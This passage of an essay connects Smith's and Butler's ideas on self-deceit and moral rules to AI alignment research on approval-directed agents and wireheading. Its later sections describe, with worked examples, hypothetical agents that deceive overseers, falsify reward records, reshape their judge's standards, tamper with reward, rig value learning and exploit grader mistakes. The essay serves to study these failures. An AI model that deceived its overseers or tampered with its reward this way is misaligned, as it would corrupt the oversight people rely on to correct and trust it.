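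Butler also recommends the golden rule, that people should treat others as they want to be treated, and divides it into two exercises. The seller imagines another man hiding the lameness, and he imagines being the buyer, so that he feels the wrong as well as seeing it. Butler admits that the rule "may be dishonestly applied", since a person may not be impartial enough to apply it justly. For example, the seller might picture himself as a buyer who only rides gently. Still, Butler thinks that people who try may discover the truth by accident. Unlike Smith's rules, Butler's exercises require a fresh judgment from a man who already has a stake, but they can also expose wrongs that no rule covers.

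### A hundred promises

A strict rule will sometimes be wrong, so whether it is worth adopting depends on how badly people misjudge the exceptions. Suppose a dealer promises a hundred times to deliver a horse on a certain day, and in 5 cases he would be right to break his promise, say because his child is dangerously ill. If he decides case by case, he finds a good reason to break it in those 5 and in 25 others where he merely has something better to do. Suppose also that each promise he wrongly breaks does 10 units of harm, and each promise he wrongly keeps does 20, because leaving a sick child is worse than keeping a customer waiting.

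If he judges case by case, his 25 wrongful breaches do 250 units of harm. If he never breaks a promise, the 5 missed exceptions do 100. The two policies would do equal harm if he made only 10 wrongful breaches along with the 5 justified ones, so he should trust his own judgment only if it would allow him fewer than 15 breaches in all. If each missed exception did more than 50 units of harm, the strict rule would be the worse policy even for a man this biased.

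The rule helps less if he can persuade himself that it doesn't apply. Suppose he never knowingly breaks a promise, but 12 times he decides, without good reason, that "Tuesday, if I can" was not really a promise. He then commits 12 wrongful breaches and still keeps the 5 promises he should have broken. With 15 wrongful breaches, he would do no better than without a rule. He might do best with an exception fixed beforehand. If he excuses himself only when a doctor has called at the house, he might make 3 of the 5 justified breaches and 4 wrongful ones.

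| What the dealer does | Wrongful breaches | Justified breaches missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each case as it comes | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| Keeps every promise | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Keeps the rule but explains away 12 promises | 12 | 5 | 220 |
| Allows one exception, fixed in advance | 4 | 2 | 80 |

The dealer would struggle to do this sum himself. He thinks all 30 of his breaches are justified, so he would calculate that a strict rule would cost 600 and his own judgment would cost nothing. The rule looks more pointless to him the more he has deceived himself. He would have to estimate his bias by watching other dealers, or follow Butler and assume he is no better than they are.

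### Rules against excuses

In *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning*, Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2019) analyse the arguments people make and pass on to justify their conduct. They distinguish "narratives", which are arguments that a person ought to do something or may do as they please in particular circumstances, from "imperatives", which are general moral rules. They describe how excusing narratives let people act badly and keep a good image by playing down the harm to others, exaggerating how burdensome it would be to behave decently, or suggesting that their own choice makes no difference.

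The horse seller can do all of these. He can tell himself that a gentle rider will hardly notice the leg, that he can't feed his family on £15, and that if he doesn't sell the man a lame horse, another dealer will. Each excuse is about how much good his honesty would do in this case. A man who simply follows the rule never asks that, so he has no use for the excuses.

Even someone who cares only about consequences may have a reason to follow a rule without judging each case. In a related draft, Falk and Tirole look for conditions under which people who otherwise weigh consequences follow a rule for its own sake, as Kant recommended. The hundred promises suggest one such condition, that the person knows his own judgment is biased. Bénabou and colleagues also discuss stories that support better norms by making people feel more responsible, and Nathan's parable is a story of this kind.

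### Room to interpret

Some rules leave more room for excuses than others. In chapter 6 of Part III, Smith compares the rules of justice to the rules of grammar, and those of the other virtues to critics' advice on how to write elegantly. A man who owes ten pounds must pay exactly ten pounds, when he agreed to or when the lender asks for it. The rules of gratitude are much vaguer. If a friend lent you money when you were in trouble, Smith says that no general rule can settle whether you should now lend him some, how much, or for how long. Depending on the circumstances, a man may refuse to lend a halfpenny and still be perfectly grateful, or lend ten times what he received and still be ungrateful.

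Smith wants people to keep the rules of justice without refining them. A man often becomes a villain, he says, the moment he begins to quibble, even in his own heart, about whether a violation would do any harm. The thief supposes that a rich man won't miss what he takes, and the adulterer supposes that the husband will never find out. Smith thinks there is no limit to what people may do once they accept such reasoning. This is an exaggeration, since many people tell harmless lies and never commit serious crimes. But the hundred promises support a milder claim, that someone who lets himself make harmless exceptions will probably make too many.

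Butler thinks most self-deceit happens where rules are loose and people have to rely on their own judgment. He calls duties without fixed limits, such as charity, "the very province of self-deceit". A man can usually tell whether he has stolen something, but nobody can say exactly where insisting on one's rights ends and oppression begins, so each person decides for himself. If Butler is right, Smith's remedy of fixed rules works best where people are least likely to deceive themselves.

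Precise rules leave gaps too. Butler points out that David cannot have deluded himself about whether adultery and murder were wrong, so he must have found his excuse in the circumstances. Someone who adopts a rule has settled the standard, but he still has to give the account. The horse seller can keep perfectly to "never hide a lameness you know of" by deciding that the horse was only stiff, or by sending the farrier away. He would have less to decide if his rule were "tell the buyer about every day on which the horse limped". He might still forget a day, but wet roads would no longer excuse him. (People who write principles for an AI system also have to choose between broad and narrow wording.)

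### When the rule itself is bad

People learn their rules from those around them. Suppose the young dealer had heard about the blind mare at a fair where everyone laughed and said that the widow should have looked at the mare's eyes. He might have concluded that buyers must look after themselves. He would have formed this rule just as Smith describes, from another man's conduct and with nothing to gain, and he would have been satisfied that it was right because everyone agreed. Years later he could sell a lame horse without any doubt. The factions that Smith blames for corrupting the inner judge do something similar when they teach their members that promises to heretics don't count.

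A person with a bad rule may also suppress feelings that would have guided him better. Smith's example is Voltaire's tragedy *Mahomet*, in which two virtuous young people come to believe that God has commanded them to kill an old man who has been kind to them and who, unknown to them, is their father. Compassion and gratitude torment them, but they obey, and immediately afterwards they discover that they were deceived. Like the man in a rage, who trembles because his passion urges him to break a good rule, they are torn between a rule and a feeling, though their rule is bad. Neither he nor they could tell from the struggle itself whether the rule was good.

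Smith also imagines a bigoted Roman Catholic during the massacre of St Bartholomew, who saves some Protestants out of pity although he thinks it his duty to destroy them. The man does right only because he fails to follow his rule. Smith is glad that he saves them but does not fully admire him, because the man does not approve of what he is doing.

Smith thinks such cases are unusual. He says false religion is almost the only thing that can badly distort people's idea of their duty, and that otherwise common sense will keep anyone who means well fairly close to right conduct. This is hard to reconcile with his view that political factions also corrupt people. He did not list chapter 6 among the chapters he had altered most for the 1790 edition, so the remark may date from an earlier one. In chapter 5 he admits that religion can undermine morality when some party has taught people to put ceremonies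 before justice and to imagine that they can bargain with God for permission to commit fraud and violence.

### Reminders

Smith's kind of rule is hard to create in a laboratory because people need to have respected it for years. Researchers have instead reminded people of a rule, or asked them to promise to keep one, before giving them a chance to cheat.

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published a well-known study of moral reminders with 229 participants. Participants first tried to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then looked for pairs of numbers in grids that added up to exactly 10, and two participants, picked at random, would receive $10 for every grid they had solved. Some handed in their work, while others kept it and reported only a total, so they could cheat. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled books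 claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Among those who could not cheat, the averages were 3.06 and 3.12, so the reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in 25 laboratories, following a plan that the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis used the 19 laboratories that met all the conditions or had permission for an exception. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, a difference that could be due to chance. No laboratory found a statistically significant reduction in cheating, and the effect did not vary significantly with how religious a laboratory's participants were.

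But there was hardly any cheating to prevent. People who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, compared with 1.16 in the original study. Only people who had just recalled the Commandments claimed significantly more when they could cheat, by about a quarter of a grid. The replication is strong evidence against the original result, but weaker evidence about people who would otherwise have cheated a lot. According to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating* (2018), the researchers thought that participants might know more about research on dishonesty than participants did a decade earlier.

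Smith's theory gives little reason to expect much from this reminder. He held that people keep a rule because they have come to revere it, and recalling a list for two minutes doesn't create reverence. The participants also had to decide for themselves whether a commandment against stealing or lying applied to their score on a number puzzle.

### Oaths

An oath is closer to the resolution Smith has in mind, because the person commits himself before he gives in to temptation. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their income, and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. Without an oath, people reported 82.3 per cent of their income on average.

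Ten of the oaths improved on this significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. People who declared that they would "provide honest information in this study" reported 85.0 per cent. Those who promised honest information about their final income from the sorting task reported 89.7 per cent, the highest figure, and those who acknowledged that misreporting was forbidden reported 89.4. Grander oaths often had less effect. People who swore that they were honest by character reported 84.7 per cent, and those who swore to earn the trust of their fellow citizens reported 82.7, hardly more than those who swore nothing.

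This fits Smith's preference for exact rules. Someone who has promised to be honest in general can tell himself that under-reporting his income a little isn't really dishonest, but this is harder if he has promised to report that income truthfully. Another explanation is that some people thought misreporting was a normal part of the game until they took the oath. The oath would then have corrected a misunderstanding, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about how these people deceive themselves.

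The effects were also small. The best of the 21 oaths probably came out ahead partly by luck, and when Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for this, its effect was 0.17 standard deviations, barely above the 0.15 they had chosen as the smallest effect of interest. The average effect of all the oaths was 0.09. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects had found 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after corrections for unpublished studies. Zickfeld and colleagues add that cases of fraud and failed replications have cast doubt on whether oaths work.

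People who swore directly before reporting their income were slightly more honest than people who swore before earning it, though this difference was even smaller. If an oath begins to lose its effect within one short experiment, it is a poor substitute for a rule that someone has respected since childhood. Even among people who took the most effective oath, 18.5 per cent misreported their income, compared with 31.3 per cent of those who took none. Some of them may have known that they were breaking their word, like Smith's man in a rage, while others may have found a reason why it didn't apply, and we can't tell which from their tax returns.

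## How could an artificial agent be rewarded by an imagined judge?

Rules and oaths can only help someone who already minds how his conduct would look to a fair onlooker. A machine would not mind unless somebody built it to. Steven Byrnes has a hypothesis about why people mind, and he is studying whether engineers could build something similar into a brain-like AGI, a machine that would learn and choose by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built such a machine, and his design based on the hypothesis is still rough. The hypothesis could be true even if the design would not work.

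### From real approval to pride

Byrnes thinks the brain has an inborn reward function that marks dozens of things as good or bad, such as eating when hungry or being in pain, and so shapes what a person learns to want. One part, which he calls Approval Reward, responds to what other people feel about us. When the horse seller talks to an older dealer he admires and the dealer looks pleased with him, the seller's brain produces a pleasant signal. If the dealer looks disgusted, the signal is unpleasant. The signal is strongest when the two men are face to face and the dealer matters a great deal to the seller, and it may not come at all if the seller thinks of the dealer as an enemy. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

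The same signal is weaker when the seller only imagines the dealer's reaction. Byrnes thinks the reward function responds to thoughts that resemble the real situation as well as to the situation itself. Fear works like this too. A man sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though he knows it can't get out. The same kind of response would explain why Smith's undetected criminal feels ashamed.

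Imagined approval is weak, but it is immediate and easy to get, so people turn to it constantly. Byrnes guesses that some do so 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed himself doing it when he asked why he always wanted to re-read his own blog posts after someone important to him had praised them. He decided he was picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it. Pride, in his account, is the pleasure people get from moments like these. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride whenever he puts a pair on.

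Byrnes thinks the habit also builds a person's picture of himself. When someone thinks about himself as a person, he sees himself roughly as others would, so the thought feels good when others would admire what it shows. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers, he will say that he is addicted to a silly book and has skipped his walk again. If they admire readers, he will complain that restlessness keeps him from his book. His likes are the same in both cases, but he counts a different one as what he really wants, and Byrnes expects him to use his willpower to pursue it.

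Smith also traced the wish to deserve approval to admiration for other people's qualities. But his inner judge is well informed and impartial, while the judge in Byrnes's account is anyone the person admires, so a young man who admires a gang leader will be proud of being ruthless. Approval Reward may explain why people have an inner judge, but it gives no reason to expect that judge to be fair.

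The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Byrnes has proposed a circuit in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found some of the groups of neurons it needs. Most of his support comes from everyday life, and he uses the idea to explain so much of it, from fashion to the satisfaction of saving up for a car, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. He also thinks that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward, a conjecture that researchers could in principle test.

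### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes is interested in pride because it seems to stop people from cheating for approval. He explains how in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), using the example of a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. (IDA is a training method, described below, that Byrnes thinks would not work very well.) He claims that behind Alex's pride is at least one person whom Alex greatly admires and who thinks well of honesty. He calls this person Hugh.

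Alex would love Hugh to think well of him. Suppose he sees a way to trick Hugh into believing that he is honest, and is sure it would work. If he simply wanted as much approval from Hugh as possible, he would do it, because Hugh would end up impressed. But Alex has to consider the plan first, and while doing so he imagines what Hugh would think of it. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad to Alex, and he drops it.

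The real Hugh would never learn of the trick, but the imagined Hugh knows about it because he exists in Alex's mind, where the plan is. As Byrnes remarks elsewhere, our friends can't read our minds, but our own reward function can. He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees the robot following rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to value being noticed following the rules, which is compatible with deceiving its owner whenever it can get away with it.

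Byrnes allows that Alex may trick Hugh anyway if he has motives stronger than pride. Only Alex's beliefs about Hugh matter, and Hugh may in fact be a liar. Hugh need not even exist, because people can take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want them to. A cartoon character can't be deceived into thinking better of someone, so a person who acts from this sort of pride can't be planning to win more of its approval later.

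Byrnes suggests that Alex might stand for an AI and Hugh for the human who supervises it. Honesty might stand for a wider set of traits, including loyalty, obedience and forthrightness.

### Which judge scores the plan

Designers of artificial agents had thought about Alex's temptation in a more abstract form. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about it in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He distinguishes an easy and a hard version of "wireheading", in which an agent gets its reward by interfering with whatever produces it. (The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres.)

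Suppose an honest man employs an artificial agent to sell the lame horse. The agent has discovered that the horse is lame, but the owner has not. The agent's designers want it to act in ways the owner approves of, and they record his approval as a score, normally out of 10. The table gives invented scores for four plans.

| Plan | Score on record afterwards | What the owner really thinks afterwards | What the owner would think now if he knew the plan |
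|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner and the buyer about the leg, and take £15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the lameness from both of them, and take £40 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Persuade the owner that buyers should look out for themselves, then hide the lameness from the buyer | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sell nothing, and change the recorded score to 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that chooses whatever will produce the highest recorded score will falsify the record. Demski calls this the easy problem, and it affects any agent that predicts its reward and acts to raise it. The solution is an agent that evaluates plans by its current measure, without considering what score that measure will give later. Demski calls this an observation-utility agent. If the current measure is how well the agent has sold the horse, a plan that sells no horse rates badly, whatever score is recorded. Byrnes traces the idea through Demski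 to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who credited Nick Hay, and notes that Everitt and colleagues analysed it in detail in 2019. He thinks human brains work more or less this way, and points out that plenty of people would refuse the wire.

This solution fails if the agent's present measure is the owner's approval. The agent would have no reason to falsify the record, since the record is not the owner's opinion. But it could raise his opinion by hiding the lameness from him, and raise it further by changing his idea of right and wrong. Demski calls this the hard problem. The approval-directed agent, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2014, is meant to solve it. This agent estimates the rating its overseer would give each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest rating. The honest owner would give a rating of 1 to a plan to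 talk him out of his honesty, so the agent tells the buyer about the leg.

When the present judge does the scoring, an agent gains nothing by corrupting his standard, because he scores that change by the standard he still has. The agent can still gain by giving him a flattering account of its conduct, which is how Smith's horse seller can be acquitted by a stranger he imagines as perfectly fair.

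Christiano gave an example to show why an agent that learns from ratings its overseer may enter later still would not try to influence them. Suppose the overseer always rates action Y 0.1 higher than action X, but doing X makes him raise all his ratings by 0.2. If he would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, he will give X 0.7 after the agent has done it. An agent that treats the rating it receives as its reward will do X, since it would get only 0.6 for Y. Christiano's agent compares the ratings that the same overseer would give to both actions. In his usual mood he prefers Y by 0.6 to 0.5, and in the generous mood that X causes he prefers it by 0.8 to 0.7, so the agent does Y. This only works if the overseer also rates the action the agent didn't take, or the agent can estimate that rating.

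So the protection comes from using one judge to compare all the options, and an agent can lose it if it scores each option by a different judge. Dewey also described an agent of this kind, a "value learner", which starts out uncertain about what is valuable. According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such an agent is meant to work out the measure of value from experience, so that nobody has to write it out by hand.

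According to *Value learners & wireheading*, an online discussion of Dewey's paper, a value learner scores each possible future by the values it would hold if that future came about. In the discussion's example, a drone can bring you a sandwich at home or at work. It thinks you probably want the sandwich at work, but it could phone you first. If it judged only by its present best guess, it would have no reason to phone. A value learner takes into account that if you say "home", it will then value a delivery to your home, so phoning is worthwhile. The agent's values must be able to change for it to learn, but this also lets its own actions influence which values it ends up with.

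### What the imagined Hugh would have to know

An agent that had to ask a real person about every step would be of little use. Byrnes points out that even a single person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that people would struggle to read an AGI's plans at all. So the agent needs a learned model of Hugh's judgment. Its builders then have to know what happens when the model and the real Hugh would disagree. Demski had already asked how anyone could trust such a model.

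Hugh's knowledge limits the stand-in too. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh can't approve or disapprove, because he doesn't know what they are. Christiano acknowledged the limit, noting that his agent does something only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. He hoped to get round it by improving agents and overseers together in small steps, with increasingly capable AI systems helping people to oversee the next ones. Iterated distillation and amplification, the IDA in Byrnes's title, grew out of this hope. Byrnes does not think any version of IDA would produce a system powerful enough to matter.

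Even on matters he understands, Hugh has to show in his ratings how much worse the other actions are as well as which is best. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, but believes that its overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for taking another road, so it drives across. If he rated the other road 0.999 even when the bridge was sound, because it takes only a few minutes longer, the agent would take the other road.

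Human pride shows that people can be guided by an imagined judge who understands less than they do. Byrnes told a reader of his post that a physicist might work on string theory in a way he imagines Jesus or a cartoon character approving of, though neither could evaluate string theory. The imagined judge influences whether the physicist is honest about his results, and the physicist relies on his training to tell whether they are right. But honesty can depend on technical details. If a plan is dishonest because of a misleading choice of data, for example, a judge who can't follow the details won't object unless the physicist explains why the choice is misleading.

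### Byrnes's own doubts

Byrnes ends the story of Alex and Hugh by saying he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AGI. When a reader asked how anyone could correct imagined approval that had drifted away from what is good, he replied that the post contained no plan for making AGI safe, and added, "I have no such plan". He studies what people sometimes do, even if only a few people do it, because it shows what a brain can do. He compares this to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that did not look like a bird.

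Copying the human mechanism would be hard. The builders would have to find the AGI's learned concepts of human feelings, such as being pleased with someone, among many unlabelled patterns inside the system. They would also have to make sure it used these concepts when it noticed or thought about people, and then write a reward function that responded to those thoughts. Byrnes says almost all agents in existing research are rewarded for outward behaviour, like the robot with the button. He adds that the same reward might produce a different character in an AGI, because it would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among human beings.

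Byrnes has since become more doubtful about the route through Hugh. If an AGI learned from Hugh's real reactions, it would have been honest on only some of the occasions when Hugh expressed approval. Byrnes thinks the AGI would therefore learn to come across well to Hugh before it learned to be honest, because how it comes across affects Hugh's reaction immediately and so is easier to learn. If Byrnes is right, Alex is a poor model for training an AGI, even if he is a good description of some people.

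Byrnes now prefers that the builders start by giving the AGI an inborn dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He expects that it would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same, much as someone who loves the taste of wine may come to admire connoisseurs and be proud to be one. He admits that this describes his own temperament, and that familiarity may be part of its appeal. His current favourite plan is to build an AGI like this, which would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it had found. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

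Byrnes also doubts whether an imagined judge would restrain a powerful AGI. When he is tempted to say something false, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed, but an AGI that was sure nobody could catch it might have no such picture. On the other hand, he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, and he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly wants to be honest and correct, rather than to avoid being caught. This is close to Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it, but it rests on one man's view of his own motives, and Smith's chapter on self-deceit gives us reason to distrust such evidence. Byrnes himself thinks that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power only in certain kinds of agent. He also hasn't settled how far the inner judge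 should go on learning from real people.

### Observers made of words

Current language models are not brain-like AGI, and they acquire much of their behaviour by imitating human writing. People have Approval Reward, so Byrnes isn't surprised that the models behave to some extent as if they had it too. Some researchers see this resemblance as a reason for hope, while others think it is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI.

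A developer could also write an imagined observer into a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ask what a fair and well-informed person would think of its answer. Anyone could read that instruction and argue about whether it describes a good judge, whereas Alex's idea of Hugh exists only in his head. But the model would still have to supply the observer's verdict, which it would generate as text, just as it generates the answer. Unlike the imagined Hugh's disgust, which is a punishment for Alex, an unfavourable verdict would not punish the model. It would change the answer only if the model had learned to act on its own verdicts.

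The written observer would become a source of reward if developers used its verdicts to train the model to give more of the kinds of answer that passed. How much the model improved would then depend on how strictly it judged answers like its own.

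## Could such an agent reshape its judge to approve of itself?

An agent that is rewarded by a judge in its own mind might deliberately make the judge more lenient, because it has worked out that a lenient judge gives more reward. It might also do so by accident, through many small acts that each look harmless. Scoring every plan by the judge's current standards protects well against deliberate corruption but much less well against the accidental kind.

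### Talking oneself out of a promise

Suppose an artificial agent runs a hay business and has promised to deliver a load to a customer on Friday. On Thursday somebody else offers more for the same hay. The agent's reward is its gain from the deal plus the verdict of its inner judge. Suppose that if it keeps the promise, it gains nothing extra and the judge gives it +1, for a total of 1. If it breaks the promise, it gains 2 and the judge gives it -2, for a total of 0. The agent therefore does better to keep the promise.

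But the agent could also spend Thursday evening persuading itself that the promise is void, then sell the hay to the other buyer on Friday morning. By then the judge would see only a sensible sale and give +1.

| Plan | Gain | Present judge's verdict | Total by present judge | Later judge's verdict | Total by later judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Break it | 2 | -2 | 0 | -2 | 0 |
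| Talk itself into thinking the promise void, then break it | 2 | -2 | 0 | +1 | 3 |

An agent that adds up the reward it will actually receive chooses to deceive itself, because doing so earns it 3 instead of 1. It would do the same for any gain, however small, since the later judge gives it +1 whether it delivers the hay or sells it. It also risks nothing by trying, because if it can't persuade itself, it can still deliver on Friday and receive 1.

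An agent that scores plans by its present judge gives this plan 0 and rejects it. On Thursday the judge still knows that the promise is binding and, like the Hugh Alex imagines, he hears the whole plan. He might even score it below 0, since he could object to the self-deceit as well as the broken promise.

The present judge doesn't always make the agent keep its promise. If the other buyer offered a gain of 4, breaking the promise would score 2 even by the present judge, and the agent would sell. But it would know that it was breaking its word, and it would have no reason to persuade itself first that doing so was acceptable.

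The self-deceiving agent does what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the reward designers intend, which depends on whether the agent does the task, from the reward the agent observes. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the observed reward, so that it no longer indicates whether the agent did the task. They exclude "gaming" from this definition, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen measure and leaves the process alone. If the judge asked only whether a cart had arrived on Friday, the agent could game him by sending an empty cart.

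Everitt and colleagues divide tampering much as this report divides the corruption of the inner judge. An agent can tamper with the function that turns information into reward, which corresponds to the judge's standard. The hay agent would do this by deciding that promises to small customers don't bind. An agent can also tamper with the information the function receives, which corresponds to the judge's account of the facts. The hay agent would do this by deciding that the customer has surely bought hay elsewhere. Designers often train reward functions on human feedback, so an agent might also tamper with that feedback. In one hypothetical case, an agent has to learn from people which of two things to collect, rocks or diamonds, but it would earn more if it altered its reward function and kept people from correcting it.

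In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent has a goal of tampering only if it can tamper and doing so would raise its reward. If the present judge does the scoring, the agent gains nothing by changing his standard. But an agent can change its judge without having that as a goal. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions in ways that produce more "likes". An algorithm could do this without representing anybody's emotions, if it repeated whatever had earned likes before.

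### Drift without a plan

Suppose the hay agent never plans to corrupt anything. Its judge has to learn what counts as acceptable, and learns this partly from the deliveries he has already approved, as people learn what is normal from what usually happens. At first he accepts no lateness. Each delivery arrives half a day later than he currently allows, but the agent describes it to him as on time. He approves it and moves his standard a tenth of the way towards that delivery's timing. These numbers are also invented for illustration.

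Each delivery therefore moves the standard by 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 days, and 100 deliveries move it by five days. The hundredth load arrives almost five and a half days late, about eleven times as late as the first, yet the agent has never gone more than half a day beyond what its judge allowed at the time. Scoring each delivery by the present judge doesn't prevent this, because he believes the false account and so sees no change in himself to object to.

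Complaints from real customers can slow this drift. Suppose that each delivery has a 5 per cent chance of drawing a complaint, and that a complaint removes half of the error in the standard. Complaints then reduce a drift of D days by 0.05 × 0.5 × D, or 0.025D, per delivery on average, while each delivery adds 0.05 days. These effects balance when D is about 2. In general, if b is the overstep, a is the fraction of it that the standard absorbs and p is the chance of a complaint, the drift settles near ab/(0.5p).

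| Chance of a complaint after each delivery | Where the drift settles | Average drift after 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | It never settles | 5 days |
| 1 per cent | About 10 days | 3.9 days |
| 5 per cent | About 2 days | 1.8 days |
| 20 per cent | About half a day | Half a day |

So complaints limit the error without removing it, and the rarer they are, the more error remains. An agent that cut the chance of a complaint from 5 per cent to 1 per cent by choosing undemanding customers would eventually drift five times as far.

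The large drift in the model depends on two assumptions. The first is that every mistake favours the agent, as the experiments on memory found among people who had fallen short of their own standard. If the agent were early as often as it was late, the changes would mostly cancel out, and after 100 deliveries the standard would usually be within a day of where it started. The second is that the agent always wants a bit more than its judge allows. If it never wanted to be more than half a day late by the calendar, the standard would move by half a day and stop. Someone who wants an extra hour in bed may have such a limit, but someone who wants money may not.

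### Learning that the learner can steer

Like Dewey's value learner, the judge has to be able to change in order to learn, which also makes it possible for him to drift. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. Such an agent may choose its actions so that it learns something convenient.

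Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept whatever answer a parent gives. It is easier to do well as a banker, which they represent as a reward of 10 for a banker's career and 1 for a doctor's. If the mother and father always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, it doesn't matter which parent he asks, because he discovers the same answer either way. They call this learning "uninfluenceable", since the result depends on how the world is and not on what the learner does.

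Now suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". He can pick his career by picking which parent to ask, and he will ask his mother. This kind of learning is "riggable", meaning that the learner's choices can change what he should expect, on average, to end up valuing. If his parents always agreed, the learning would not be riggable, because he would expect the same mixture of the two careers whichever parent he asked.

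The hay agent can face the same choice. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the customer would gladly release it from its promise. Phoning her will make it certain one way or the other, but before the call, the probability it expects to hold afterwards still averages 10 per cent. The call is worth making because it raises the agent's average payoff from 1 to 1.2. If she releases the agent, it sells the hay for a total of 3, and if she doesn't, it delivers for 1.

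It could instead phone a friend who tells everybody that their promises are void. A sound learner would know this about the friend and would still think the chance was 10 per cent after the call. But if the agent's judge adopts whatever the friend says, the agent can raise the judge's estimate from 10 to 100 per cent by choosing whom to phone. It would even pay the friend a fee of 1, because it would then expect 3 less the fee, or 2, which is more than the 1.2 it expects from phoning the customer.

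The agent wastes the fee whether or not the customer wants her hay. If she does, selling it scores 2 - 2 - 1, or -1, by the standard that really applies, and delivering it would have scored 1. If she doesn't, the agent gets 2 when it could have got 3 by asking her. Armstrong and colleagues give this as one of the strangest results of riggable learning, that an agent may choose something worse by every measure it is considering in order to end up with the measure that is easiest to satisfy. Smith's litigant who bribes his judges knows that their verdict doesn't show he was right, but the agent believes what its friend tells it.

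Learning can be unsafe even when the agent can't shift its average result. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess as white or black, decided by a coin toss, and is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward and be rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the learning isn't riggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Uninfluenceable learning also prevents this, because its result depends on facts the agent can't alter.

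By this test, the drifting judge can be rigged, though nobody is rigging him. If the agent always delivers on time, his standard stays where it is, and if the agent is always half a day late, his standard moves by five days. An agent that looked ahead and scored its plans by the later judge's standard could use this to get him to accept almost any delay. Our agent doesn't look ahead, but its judge still comes to accept such delays, only more slowly.

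### Looking for the judge's mistakes

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent whose aim is a good verdict would be dangerous to build even if it couldn't change its judge at all, either by accident or by choosing what the judge learns. He calls this aim "grader optimisation". In his example, an agent wants high marks from a grader that marks each plan by how many diamonds it would produce. The agent doesn't want the diamonds themselves, so if a plan that produces none would confuse the grader into giving it an enormous mark, the agent prefers that plan to any honest one.

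An ordinary judge makes mistakes, and an agent that searches widely will find them. Imagine a judge who gives the best honest plan 8 out of 10 and judges nearly all other plans correctly, except that one plan in a thousand is bad and he mistakenly gives it 10. An agent that considers ten plans at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding one of these bad plans. If it considers a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent, and if it considers ten thousand, it is almost certain to find one and choose it. Byrnes says an ordinary person considers several plans a second, and at that rate ten thousand would take about an hour. So the agent becomes less trustworthy the more plans it considers, although neither the judge nor its own aim has changed. The horse seller does something similar when he tries one excuse after another until his imagined stranger accepts one.

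In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner says that his arguments rule out approval-directed agents, at least when they choose from a rich range of actions. Having the present judge score the actions doesn't answer this objection, because the agent doesn't need to brainwash him if it can find an action that he would already approve of by mistake.

Turner's alternative is an agent that itself has the value. A comment under his earlier post, *Don’t design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, contrasts optimising the output of a grader who values diamonds with valuing diamonds oneself. If the hay agent wanted its customer to have her hay, it would use its judge as a guide and would regard a mistaken verdict as bad luck, since such a verdict wouldn't feed her horses.

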